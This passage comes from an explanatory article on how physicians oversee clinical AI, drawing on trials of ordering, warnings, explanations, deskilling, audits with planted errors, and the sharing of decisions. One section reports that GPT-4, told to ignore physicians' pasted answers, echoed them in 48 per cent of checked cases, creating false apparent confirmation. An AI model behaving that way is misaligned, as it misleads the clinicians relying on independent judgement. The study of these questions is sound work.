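The right comparison depends on what a hospital would do otherwise. If it would let the system act alone, it needs to know whether a reviewer improves the results, and if its physicians would work without AI, it needs to know whether the system makes them worse. Either standard can be too easy to meet. Participants in the last block outperformed an AI that was never right, and a reviewer who accepts everything from an excellent system will probably do better than they would alone.

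### Does it matter who goes first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the same two orders with a much better AI. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. Twenty-seven saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical references. In both groups, the AI could then set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis.

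Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent. Those who saw it second scored 75 per cent before seeing it and 82 per cent afterwards. The adjusted difference between the groups after both had seen it was 3.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the first group did 8.9 points better (interval 1.1 to 16).

Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone averaged 87 per cent, so the trial mostly tests how well physicians use good advice. Seeing the advice early may help because physicians have not yet settled on an answer. Even so, the AI's second opinion lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases (8 per cent) and raised it in 52.

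Having physicians answer first also created a problem with the AI's answers. Physicians in the second arm pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI was supposed to disregard them in its own analysis. In 58 cases the researchers later checked, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 per cent of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. One remedy would be for the system to finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, but show that analysis only afterwards.

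Neither trial found a benefit from judging first. An earlier experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Schlicker and colleagues, found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance, so judging first may help with some tasks. Recording physicians' first judgements also lets a hospital measure their unaided accuracy, and making those judgements may help physicians stay in practice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first added about one to one and a half minutes per case.

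### Warnings and confidence signals

A warning can direct a physician's attention to the cases that most need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from the team behind the Qazi trial, reports a similar six-case test with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, but this time both groups received the same three planted errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a coloured light rating each recommendation.

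According to the trial's registration, each rating was the average of three language models' self-reported confidence in a recommendation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100 per cent, and green at 100 per cent.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a better result than in either trial of judging first, although the true effect could be small. As in the first trial, the score appears to cover all six cases, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from catching the planted errors. The trial also tested both cues together, so one of them may account for the whole gain.

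Three models had checked each recommendation and a red light showed physicians where to look, so the physicians may not have become more vigilant themselves. The light would still help patients as long as the models recognise the errors that matter. But a model may spot errors that researchers plant more easily than errors it would make itself, and GPT-5.1 was rating advice from its own model family. If all three models made the same mistake, the light could be green for wrong advice, and physicians might check that advice less carefully than they would without a light.

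Warnings also become less informative when errors are rare. Suppose a signal turns red for 90 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones. If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, the signal turns red 500 times, and 450 of the flagged recommendations are wrong. If only ten are wrong, it turns red 108 times, and nine of the flagged recommendations are wrong. Physicians who see eleven false alarms for every correct one may learn to ignore the signal.

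### When do explanations help?

An AI's explanation can help professionals catch errors by giving them something to check. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, one physician noticed that the AI had said a patient had a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold. The physician pointed this out and the AI corrected itself. If the AI had given only a diagnosis, the physician would have had no reason to look at the temperature.

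*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports the largest of these experiments on explanation formats. In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, each from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

| What the radiologist saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) | Followed the AI when its diagnosis was wrong |
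|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short reason | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column separate cases where the AI's explanation was correct from those where it was not. For the list of five, the ranges are based only on the top suggestion.

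The researchers think the step-by-step format helped radiologists judge whether the AI was right. But radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses with this format than with the one that gave little or no explanation. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed a correct diagnosis 94 per cent of the time when the explanation contained mistakes and 91 per cent of the time when it didn't. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, they should have followed the diagnosis less often when the explanation was faulty.

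Some of the gain came from more accurate advice. GPT-4's diagnoses were 80 per cent accurate when it was asked to reason step by step, compared with 75 per cent when it gave a single diagnosis and 65 per cent for the top entry when it gave a list. The step-by-step format still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference. It had no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but limiting the comparison to those cases also excluded some in which the format might have mattered.

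The result for lists is more worrying, since PreA and AMIE both present several possible diagnoses. A list of five can look complete, so a reader may choose among the entries without asking what is missing. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and these were not always the same cases. Radiologists might also have made some of the same mistakes without it.

Explanations can also change how much physicians trust an AI without changing how well they use it. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 clinicians diagnose lung conditions with an AI that presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Average trust ranged from 3.02 out of 5 for the table to 4.17 for highlighted text, but accuracy stayed between 95.5 and 97.3 per cent. The cases had only three possible answers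 and were probably too easy to reveal a difference in accuracy. The clinicians who preferred highlighted text said it was familiar and kept the full clinical context, but neither of these makes a diagnosis more likely to be right.

An explanation is therefore most likely to raise trust in a wrong answer when it sounds plausible and the professional cannot, or does not, check it against other evidence. For the 58-year-old man with chest pain, an AI might support a diagnosis of heart attack by citing his age, his smoking and his borderline troponin. All three facts are true, but they are also compatible with a torn aorta. If the AI added that the pain did not spread to his back, the physician could check this by asking him. A language model's stated reasons may also differ from the process that produced its answer, so checking each reason is not the same as checking the model.

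### Do professionals lose the skill to catch errors?

All of these remedies depend on professionals who can still do the task themselves. But in a survey reported by Scientific American, 77 per cent of American physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

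Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 colonoscopies performed without it afterwards. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The patients or the workload may have changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. On days with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was no better than before the AI was introduced. The AI may have made up for part of a loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and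 the number found per examination hardly changed.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

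| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more with the AI's help. After adjustment, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods. Small losses are still possible, and several of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last period. They had also gained many months of practice by then, which could have hidden some loss.

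Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A doctor who is used to a machine pointing out growths may search less carefully on a day without it, even if the underlying skill is intact. That would still matter to patients whenever the system was off, but it would call for a remedy such as regular sessions without AI rather than retraining.

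### Looking across many cases

A single professional sees too few cases to notice most changes in an AI system's performance. If the system's error rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, a physician who checks 20 of its outputs would expect to find two errors instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital that checks 2,000 outputs would expect to find 200 errors instead of 100, an increase that chance would almost never produce.

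In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was always wrong, so participants' 58 per cent accuracy means that they disagreed with it 58 per cent of the time. In the first block, given the AI's accuracy and theirs, they can't have disagreed with it more than about 29 per cent of the time. Only one participant in eight mentioned a decline, but anyone counting disagreements across the whole group would have seen the rate at least double.

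Hospitals can count such disagreements, usually called overrides, without knowing the correct diagnosis. The counts are hard to interpret alone, because a falling override rate may mean that the system has improved or that staff have stopped checking. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review of the field, recommends also tracking patients' outcomes, false alarms, and results for different groups of patients and types of equipment. A system can remain accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital or with one scanner model. The review also recommends testing every update against criteria set in advance and keeping the ability to suspend the system or return to the old version.

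*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a model's performance may change even without an update, because the patients, the devices or the way staff code diagnoses have changed. Hospitals may not be checking for such changes. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Some of the hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies left out.

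Reviewers also need enough time. Checking 1,000 outputs at two minutes each takes more than 33 hours, but one person working an eight-hour shift would have only about 29 seconds for each. Time does not guarantee a good review, since the heart-sound participants could replay every recording as often as they liked. To keep time for riskier decisions, a hospital could audit low-risk administrative work only afterwards, as *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests.

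### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A hospital can measure how well review works by planting errors. Staff mix outputs they know are wrong into the reviewers' normal work, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before they can affect a patient.

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60 per cent. With so few errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 36 to 81 per cent, so the reviewers' true detection rate could plausibly be well under half or as high as four in five.

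To see what this means for patients, suppose the AI makes errors in 1 per cent of cases. The expected number of errors that get past review is

number of cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

For 1,000 cases, the expected number of uncaught errors is 1,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.60) = 4, because the AI makes about ten errors and reviewers catch about six. Since the catch rate is uncertain, the expected number could be anywhere from about two to six. A larger test would narrow this range.

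| Planted errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Expected errors that get through, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 36–81% | 1.9–6.4 |
| 60 of 100 | 50–70% | 3.0–5.0 |
| 120 of 200 | 53–67% | 3.3–4.7 |

The count will vary more than this between batches of 1,000 cases, because the AI will not make exactly ten errors in each.

A catch rate is meaningless without knowing how many correct outputs reviewers reject, since somebody who rejected everything would catch all 20 planted errors. If the reviewers in the example also reject 5 per cent of the 990 correct outputs, they reject about 50 good ones to stop six bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are and what happens to a rejected output. A second look takes little effort, but replacing a correct treatment with a wrong one could harm a patient.

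The test can also make reviewers look better than they are. Adding 20 errors to 1,000 cases that already contain ten triples the error rate, and reviewers who find mistakes more often may pay closer attention. That may be a good reason to keep planting errors, but the catch rate may fall once the test ends. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones, because reviewers who catch every misspelt drug name may still overlook a missing family history.

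## What do professionals contribute that a conversational system lacks?

Catching a system's errors is only one reason to keep a professional involved. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians in the United States, argues in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) that the profession has core responsibilities it should preserve as technology changes. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told reporters that "physicians have to be in the loop", according to Advisory Board (2026). A physicians' association has an obvious interest in that conclusion, so it is worth testing the claim one part at a time. Professionals might contribute:

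- information the system does not have
- judgement about what can be done in practice
- a weighing of outcomes by what the patient values
- a relationship that affects what patients disclose and whether they follow advice
- answerability for the result

A product with access to records, cameras or sensors could supply some of these. Others come from the professional's legal and social position, and a more capable model would not change that.

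### What a physician can see and do

If the 58-year-old man with chest pain types his answers into a conversational system, the system has only what he writes. A physician at the bedside can also see that he is grey and sweating, and can measure the blood pressure in both arms, since a large difference suggests a torn aorta.

Physicians also lose the advantage of examining the patient when they answer online. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) reproduces a forum reply in which a physician tells a frightened 28-year-old that a narrowed aorta can't be confirmed or ruled out without an examination and a heart scan. ChatGPT, answering the same question, also recommended seeing a cardiologist.

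Products can close much of this gap. A nurse or a device can enter both blood pressures, and Google Research is already working on an audio-visual version of AMIE. Somebody still has to press on a painful abdomen, but that person does not have to decide on the treatment.

Physicians have no clear advantage in gathering what patients can put into words. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* argues that a good medical interview relies on trust and gentle probing, and compares today's chatbots to secretaries rather than physicians. But in 159 simulated patient exams reported by Medical Economics, physicians rated history-taking favourably in 85 per cent of cases for the AI system AMIE and 50 per cent for human physicians. Simulated patients follow a script and have no reason to feel ashamed, so the result may not apply to real patients who hide, for example,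 how much they drink.

Knowing a patient for years is harder to replace. A family doctor may take chest pain more seriously in a man who has never complained about anything. Some of that knowledge is in the medical record, and a conversational system could build up more of it. *The Digital Mirror* points out that AI therapists can retain what users tell them over time. Many professionals also lack this knowledge, as the specialists in the PreA trial did.

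Practical judgement also depends partly on information. A plan for daily blood tests won't work if the patient lives two hours from the laboratory, nor will one for an urgent scan if the scanner is closed until morning. The clinicians in the Beth Israel study wrote more practical plans than AMIE, but a system with the full record, the hospital's timetable and the patient's address might match them.

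A physician can also make options available that otherwise would not be, for instance by persuading a radiologist to open the scanner at night. Software can send the request, but the radiologist may agree because a colleague has seen the patient and vouches for the urgency. That influence comes from the physician's standing in the hospital, which a system would not gain from access to records.

### When does a human add accuracy?

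A physician can improve a model's predictions only by having information that the model lacks or by making different errors. A physician who had the same information and made the same errors about the same patients would make the same predictions.

Different errors help because they partly cancel out. Suppose a model's estimates of a patient's risk are typically off by 10 percentage points and a physician's by 20, and neither tends to be too high or too low. If their errors are unrelated, the best combination gives the model a weight of 0.8 and the physician 0.2. The typical error then falls to about 9 points:

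√(0.8² × 10² + 0.2² × 20²) ≈ 8.9

The physician's opinion helps here even though it is much less accurate than the model's. As their errors become more alike, the benefit shrinks. The physician's estimate deserves a positive weight only if

correlation between their errors < model's typical error / physician's typical error

In this example, the limit is 0.5. Shared errors are a real concern, as the Madrid simulation showed.

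*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a statistical test of whether experts use information missing from the recorded data. The test pairs patients whose recorded data are identical or nearly so, then repeatedly swaps the physicians' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the real decisions fit the patients' outcomes better than nearly all of the swapped versions, the physicians must have known something that the data did not contain. An expert can pass this test and still be less accurate than a model, because someone with valuable extra information may use the recorded data poorly.

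In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in emergency departments, where physicians had to decide whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut. They compared the physicians' decisions for 3,617 patients from three hospitals with simple rules based on the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. They judged that a patient had needed admission if the patient required an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days.

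| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians were the least accurate, but mainly because they were cautious. The most accurate rule would have sent home 27 per cent of the patients who needed admission, which few hospitals would accept. The rule with a cut-off of 1, which follows clinical guidelines, is a fairer comparison. It was slightly more accurate than the physicians but missed about 2 per cent of the patients who needed admission, compared with 1 per cent for the physicians.

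Even so, the physicians knew things the score did not capture. Among patients with the same score, those they admitted were generally more likely to have needed admission. Alur and colleagues then built a stronger predictor from the same data and checked whether adding the physicians' decisions improved it. The mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) on 724 patients set aside for testing was 0.144 without the decisions and 0.136 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

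Some of the physicians' extra information may have come from the chart rather than from looking at the patient. The score uses only nine facts, and the data are from 2014 to 2018. A current language model could read the whole chart, including the drug list and old notes, and might find some of what the physicians knew.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) gives an example where experts had no extra information. Three radiologists and eight algorithms assessed the same 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Neither group did clearly better overall. But all eight algorithms reported atelectasis in the same 148 patients, and the published rates imply that 42 of them did not have it.

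| | Atelectasis correctly reported (106 patients) | Atelectasis correctly ruled out (42 patients) | Correct in total (148 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight algorithms | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on these patients. They measured performance by correlation with the right answer, so an algorithm that gives every patient the same answer scores zero. By number of correct answers, two radiologists were ahead by one patient and the third was well behind. The right answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists, a standard that could favour people with the same training.

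The radiologists' opinions were still informative. When Radiologist 1 reported atelectasis, 79 per cent of the patients had it, compared with 49 per cent when he or she ruled it out. Whether a physician should treat a patient differently at a 49 per cent chance of atelectasis than at 79 per cent depends on how the treatment could help or harm that patient.

### The treatment threshold

In the 1970s, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. In their model, B is the net benefit of treating a person who has the disease and H is the harm of treating a person who does not, measured on the same scale. If p is the probability of disease, the expected benefit of treatment is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger when

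p > H / (H + B)

Suppose a patient has a 30 per cent chance of a disease, with B = 8 and H = 2. The threshold is 2 / (2 + 8), or 20 per cent, so the physician should treat. A second patient has the same chance of disease and the same B, but would find the side effects much worse, so H = 8. The threshold rises to 8 / (8 + 8), or 50 per cent, and the physician should not treat.

Better diagnosis would not change either decision. If an AI correctly puts the probability at 30 per cent and a physician wrongly puts it at 40, both estimates are above the first patient's threshold and below the second's. Making the same decision for both patients would be wrong for one of them. Diagnostic accuracy matters more when the probability is close to the threshold. If the first patient's true probability is 15 per cent and the physician thinks it is 30, the patient will get a treatment that does more harm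 than good on average.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, separate the medical facts from the patient's values. In their version, the threshold is

(v × h) / (r × m)

Here m is the risk of a serious event if the disease goes untreated, r is the share of those events that treatment prevents, h is the risk of a serious side effect from treatment, and v is how bad the patient considers the side effect compared with the event. Suppose the untreated disease causes a stroke in 20 per cent of patients, treatment prevents half of these strokes, and 2 per cent of treated patients have a serious bleed. A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a stroke has a threshold of 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.20), or 20 per cent. For a patient who thinks it is four times as bad, the threshold is 80 per cent. This is higher than the 50 per cent in the earlier example because treatment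 can also cause bleeds in people who have the disease, so fearing a bleed more lowers B as well as raising H.

The model assumes that no further test is available, but *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds a range of probabilities in which testing is better than either treating or waiting. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against using the original formula when the disease is defined partly by the event that treatment should prevent, as with a second blood clot, because the formula then counts that event twice. H is also an average, so it can obscure a rare but disastrous harm. For the man with chest pain, it averages the harm of a blood thinner over everyone without a heart attack, including the few with a torn aorta.

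A model can look up r, m and h at least as easily as a physician can, but v has to come from the patient. Parsons illustrates this in *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good at Diagnosing Health Problems* with two 68-year-old men who have the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to live with an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which is a more immediate danger, and has watched radiation leave a friend diminished. His doctor, who has treated him for years, recommends monitoring.

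Parsons thinks doctors are better than AI here because AI does not know which risks a patient would accept, but a doctor who hasn't asked doesn't know either. Tomás's heart failure is in his record, and he could tell a chatbot about his friend if it asked what worried him about treatment. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how designers build these systems. A doctor who knows Marcus well may be better at judging whether his wish for treatment is settled or only the shock of the first week, but Parsons offers the two men as an illustration and gives no data on how often doctors get this right. Nothing in the formula competes with the patient's values, so a doctor who replaces them with his or her own makes the same mistake as a system that ignores them.

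### Do patients respond better to a human?

People usually rate AI's written replies as more empathetic than those of healthcare professionals, even though empathy is one of the qualities they most often expect AI to lack. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies and found that 13 favoured AI. The two exceptions were both in dermatology. The average difference was 0.87 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

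The raters were often clinicians, students or members of the public rather than the patients who had asked the questions. But patients have given similar ratings. In one experiment described in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, 64 patients read answers to 100 real questions without knowing who had written them. They gave ChatGPT-4 an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the physicians 2.70. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, 830 people could rarely tell ChatGPT's responses to couple-therapy scenarios from those of 13 therapists, and they generally rated ChatGPT's higher.

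Ruben and colleagues tested how much the author's identity matters. They showed 1,454 American adults a question from a medical forum with a reply from either ChatGPT or a physician, and varied what they said about who had written it. These are the average empathy ratings out of 5:

| | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |
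| Physician's reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's replies scored about one point higher than the physicians', and labeling a reply as a physician's added about 0.3. That smaller gain comes from the physician's social position, and ChatGPT's replies benefited from the label as much as physicians' replies did. Lack of time may explain much of the larger difference. The physicians were answering strangers on a public forum, and independent coders thought their replies seemed far more rushed than ChatGPT's. They might have scored better with more time, but physicians in ordinary practice are short of time too.

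Professionals also form relationships with patients, which takes more than pleasant replies. Psychotherapists measure the *therapeutic alliance*, meaning the bond between therapist and patient and their agreement on goals and tasks. It is one of the strongest predictors of how well therapy works. *A bridge, not a destination* reports that alliance scores for chatbots sometimes match those for human therapists, but warns that users may be projecting human qualities onto the software. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports that users in a trial of Therabot, an AI therapist, also rated its empathy and their trust in it as comparable to those for human therapists.

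If a patient gets better, it may not matter that the bond was imagined. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) compared the two kinds of feedback in a Swedish trial of 263 adults with social anxiety. Participants were either on a waiting list or took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to test anxious thoughts and face feared situations. Of those who took the course, 176 also received written feedback about once a week, half from a therapist and half from an OpenAI model. The researchers told some participants the truth about the source and misled others.

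Before the trial, 74 per cent of the people screened thought treatment with human feedback was more credible. After treatment, symptom scores on a scale of 0 to 68 had fallen from about 40 to the twenties in both groups. The AI group's scores were an estimated 1.15 points worse (interval −3.62 to 5.91). Neither the actual source of the feedback nor what participants had been told about it made a detectable difference to their symptoms or to the therapeutic alliance.

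This does not establish that AI feedback is as good. Hlynsson and colleagues had set 3.32 points in advance as the largest acceptable disadvantage, and the interval extends well past that. They had planned for 480 participants but stopped early, and only 48 of the 88 people in each group completed the final questionnaire. Ten of the 13 human therapists were still students.

The trial also found no detectable benefit from feedback of either kind over taking the course alone. If the human feedback did little, the AI feedback could match it without helping much. A licensed psychologist also reviewed every AI message before it went out and changed none of them, which could mean that the messages were good or that the review was lax.

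Evidence about whether patients follow advice is thinner and somewhat more favourable to humans. *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* reports that in past studies people often failed to keep up with digital treatments, and that human support improved outcomes. Hlynsson and colleagues cite research in which human guidance improved both symptoms and adherence slightly more than automated guidance did. In their own trial, equal numbers in the AI and human groups completed the final questionnaire, a rough sign that the source of feedback did not affect whether people stayed.

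A patient may tell a trusted doctor something he would never type into a chatbot, but he may also tell a chatbot something he would be ashamed to say to a person. Students in the pilot study *Breaking Barriers* appeared comfortable confiding in a chatbot, but they were also attending group sessions with human counsellors, and the study does not compare what they told the chatbot with what they told the counsellors.

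In written communication, today's products have closed much of the gap that many people expected between them and professionals. Most of these studies involved text, so they can't show whether a familiar face or a hand on the shoulder adds anything.

### Parsons and Rodman's case for human decisions

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argued in an October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that physicians must keep treatment decisions even where AI diagnoses better. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) explains their reasoning.

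Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and health records. But while a diagnosis may have one correct answer, a treatment plan involves choosing which risks a particular patient should take. Trials and guidelines describe the patients researchers studied, and many real patients have other illnesses, different circumstances or different goals. Good care therefore often departs from the standard recommendation, and "someone must answer for that deviation". A clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". They conclude that the clinician's lasting role is accountability, which AI cannot take over however accurate it becomes.

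The argument combines a claim about responsibility with a claim about the quality of decisions. The first is persuasive because, if a treatment goes wrong, the patient needs somebody who can explain the choice, put things right where possible and bear some consequence. A language model can produce an explanation and an apology, but it has no licence to lose and no money to pay compensation. Better models will not change this, because the difference comes from the professional's legal and social position.

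The person who answers for a treatment need not be the one who chooses it. A hospital could authorise a system to make certain decisions, as at level A3, and take responsibility for them itself. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the AMA has also set out how different parties should share responsibility for decisions and failures involving clinical AI. Some physicians would rather not let AI make such decisions. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026) proposes model legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and against licensing AI "providers". Such laws would keep physicians answerable, but they would not be evidence that physicians make better decisions.

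The published account of the commentary gives no data for the second claim. Having something to lose may make clinicians more careful, but it can also make them protect themselves. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes a specialist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Following the tool could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overruling it means documenting the reasons and risking liability if the tool is right.

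Fear of blame can distort a decision by shifting the treatment threshold. The patient with a 30 per cent chance of disease and B = H = 8 has a threshold of 50 per cent, so treatment is not warranted. If the clinician fears blame for a missed diagnosis and acts as though B were 20, the threshold falls to 8 / (8 + 20), or 29 per cent, and the patient is treated against his or her own values. A system that faces no consequences for a missed diagnosis would not have that reason to overtreat, though its developer might build in a similar one, as Chen and colleagues suspected of the chatbot in Sichuan.

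Parsons and Rodman add that clinicians truly own a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. A physician who approves an AI's plan after a glance has a stake in the outcome but hasn't reasoned about the decision, so the argument counts against that kind of approval as well as against full delegation.

Researchers could test whether answerability improves decisions. They could give physicians the same cases and the same AI-written plans, and tell half that they will have to see the patient again and explain the outcome. If those physicians chose treatments that fitted the patients' stated values more closely, that would be some evidence that answerability helps. If they mostly ordered more tests, answerability would look more like a cause of defensive medicine.

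## Should the professional keep the final word when AI alone is more accurate?

Parsons and Rodman would leave treatment decisions with physicians even where AI diagnoses better. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 article in JAMA, takes the opposite view. It argues that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease, and that a physician who corrects the AI will probably make its work worse. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, the writers include the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the health technology executive Neal Khosla. Both Khoslas have an interest in that conclusion, as the AMA does in its own.

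The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular task and a particular way of sharing it. There are three main arrangements:

- full approval, in which the AI may prepare or advise but nothing happens until a professional approves it
- dual judgement, in which the AI and the professional each judge every case and a disagreement leads to a further check
- case division, in which the AI decides some cases alone and professionals decide the rest

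### The case for each arrangement

Johnetta Blakely, a cancer specialist in Tennessee, argues in Gallagher and Blakely (2026), *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI*, that a physician should review every high-stakes order that reaches a patient and make the final click, because the order carries the physician's name and licence. She is happy for AI to write notes and sort records.

Answerability is only part of the case, since a hospital could answer for a system's decisions. Full approval also gives somebody a chance to stop an error before it does harm. *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026) reports a conference example from Puneeth Indurlal of the American Oncology Network, in which an AI agent sorts cancer patients' symptom reports and fails to pass on a serious one. If the agent works alone, clinicians might not learn of the symptom until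 the patient is in hospital.

Dual judgement is attractive when the AI and the professional make different mistakes. Suppose the AI misses 10 per cent of cancers and a radiologist misses 20 per cent. If their misses are unrelated and either can call a patient back, together they miss only 2 per cent (0.10 × 0.20). But if each also wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy patients, and those errors are unrelated too, together they flag almost 10 per cent, and somebody has to check those patients.

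Case division saves the most professional time. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed a version of it in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, which RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises. They think radiologists benefit too little from working alongside AI on every image, because they don't know when to trust it and when to trust themselves. They suggest separating the work in one of three ways. The AI can go first, for example by summarising the patient's background from the records, and leave the interpretation to the radiologist. The radiologist can go first and leave the report and follow-up recommendations to the AI. Or the department can allocate whole cases, with the AI clearing normal scans alone and passing abnormal ones to the radiologist.

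Only the model that allocates whole cases delegates decisions to the AI. Rajpurkar and Topol expect departments to mix the models and want pilot programmes to test them first. They also say current evidence favours neither complete automation nor having the AI and the professional both work on everything.

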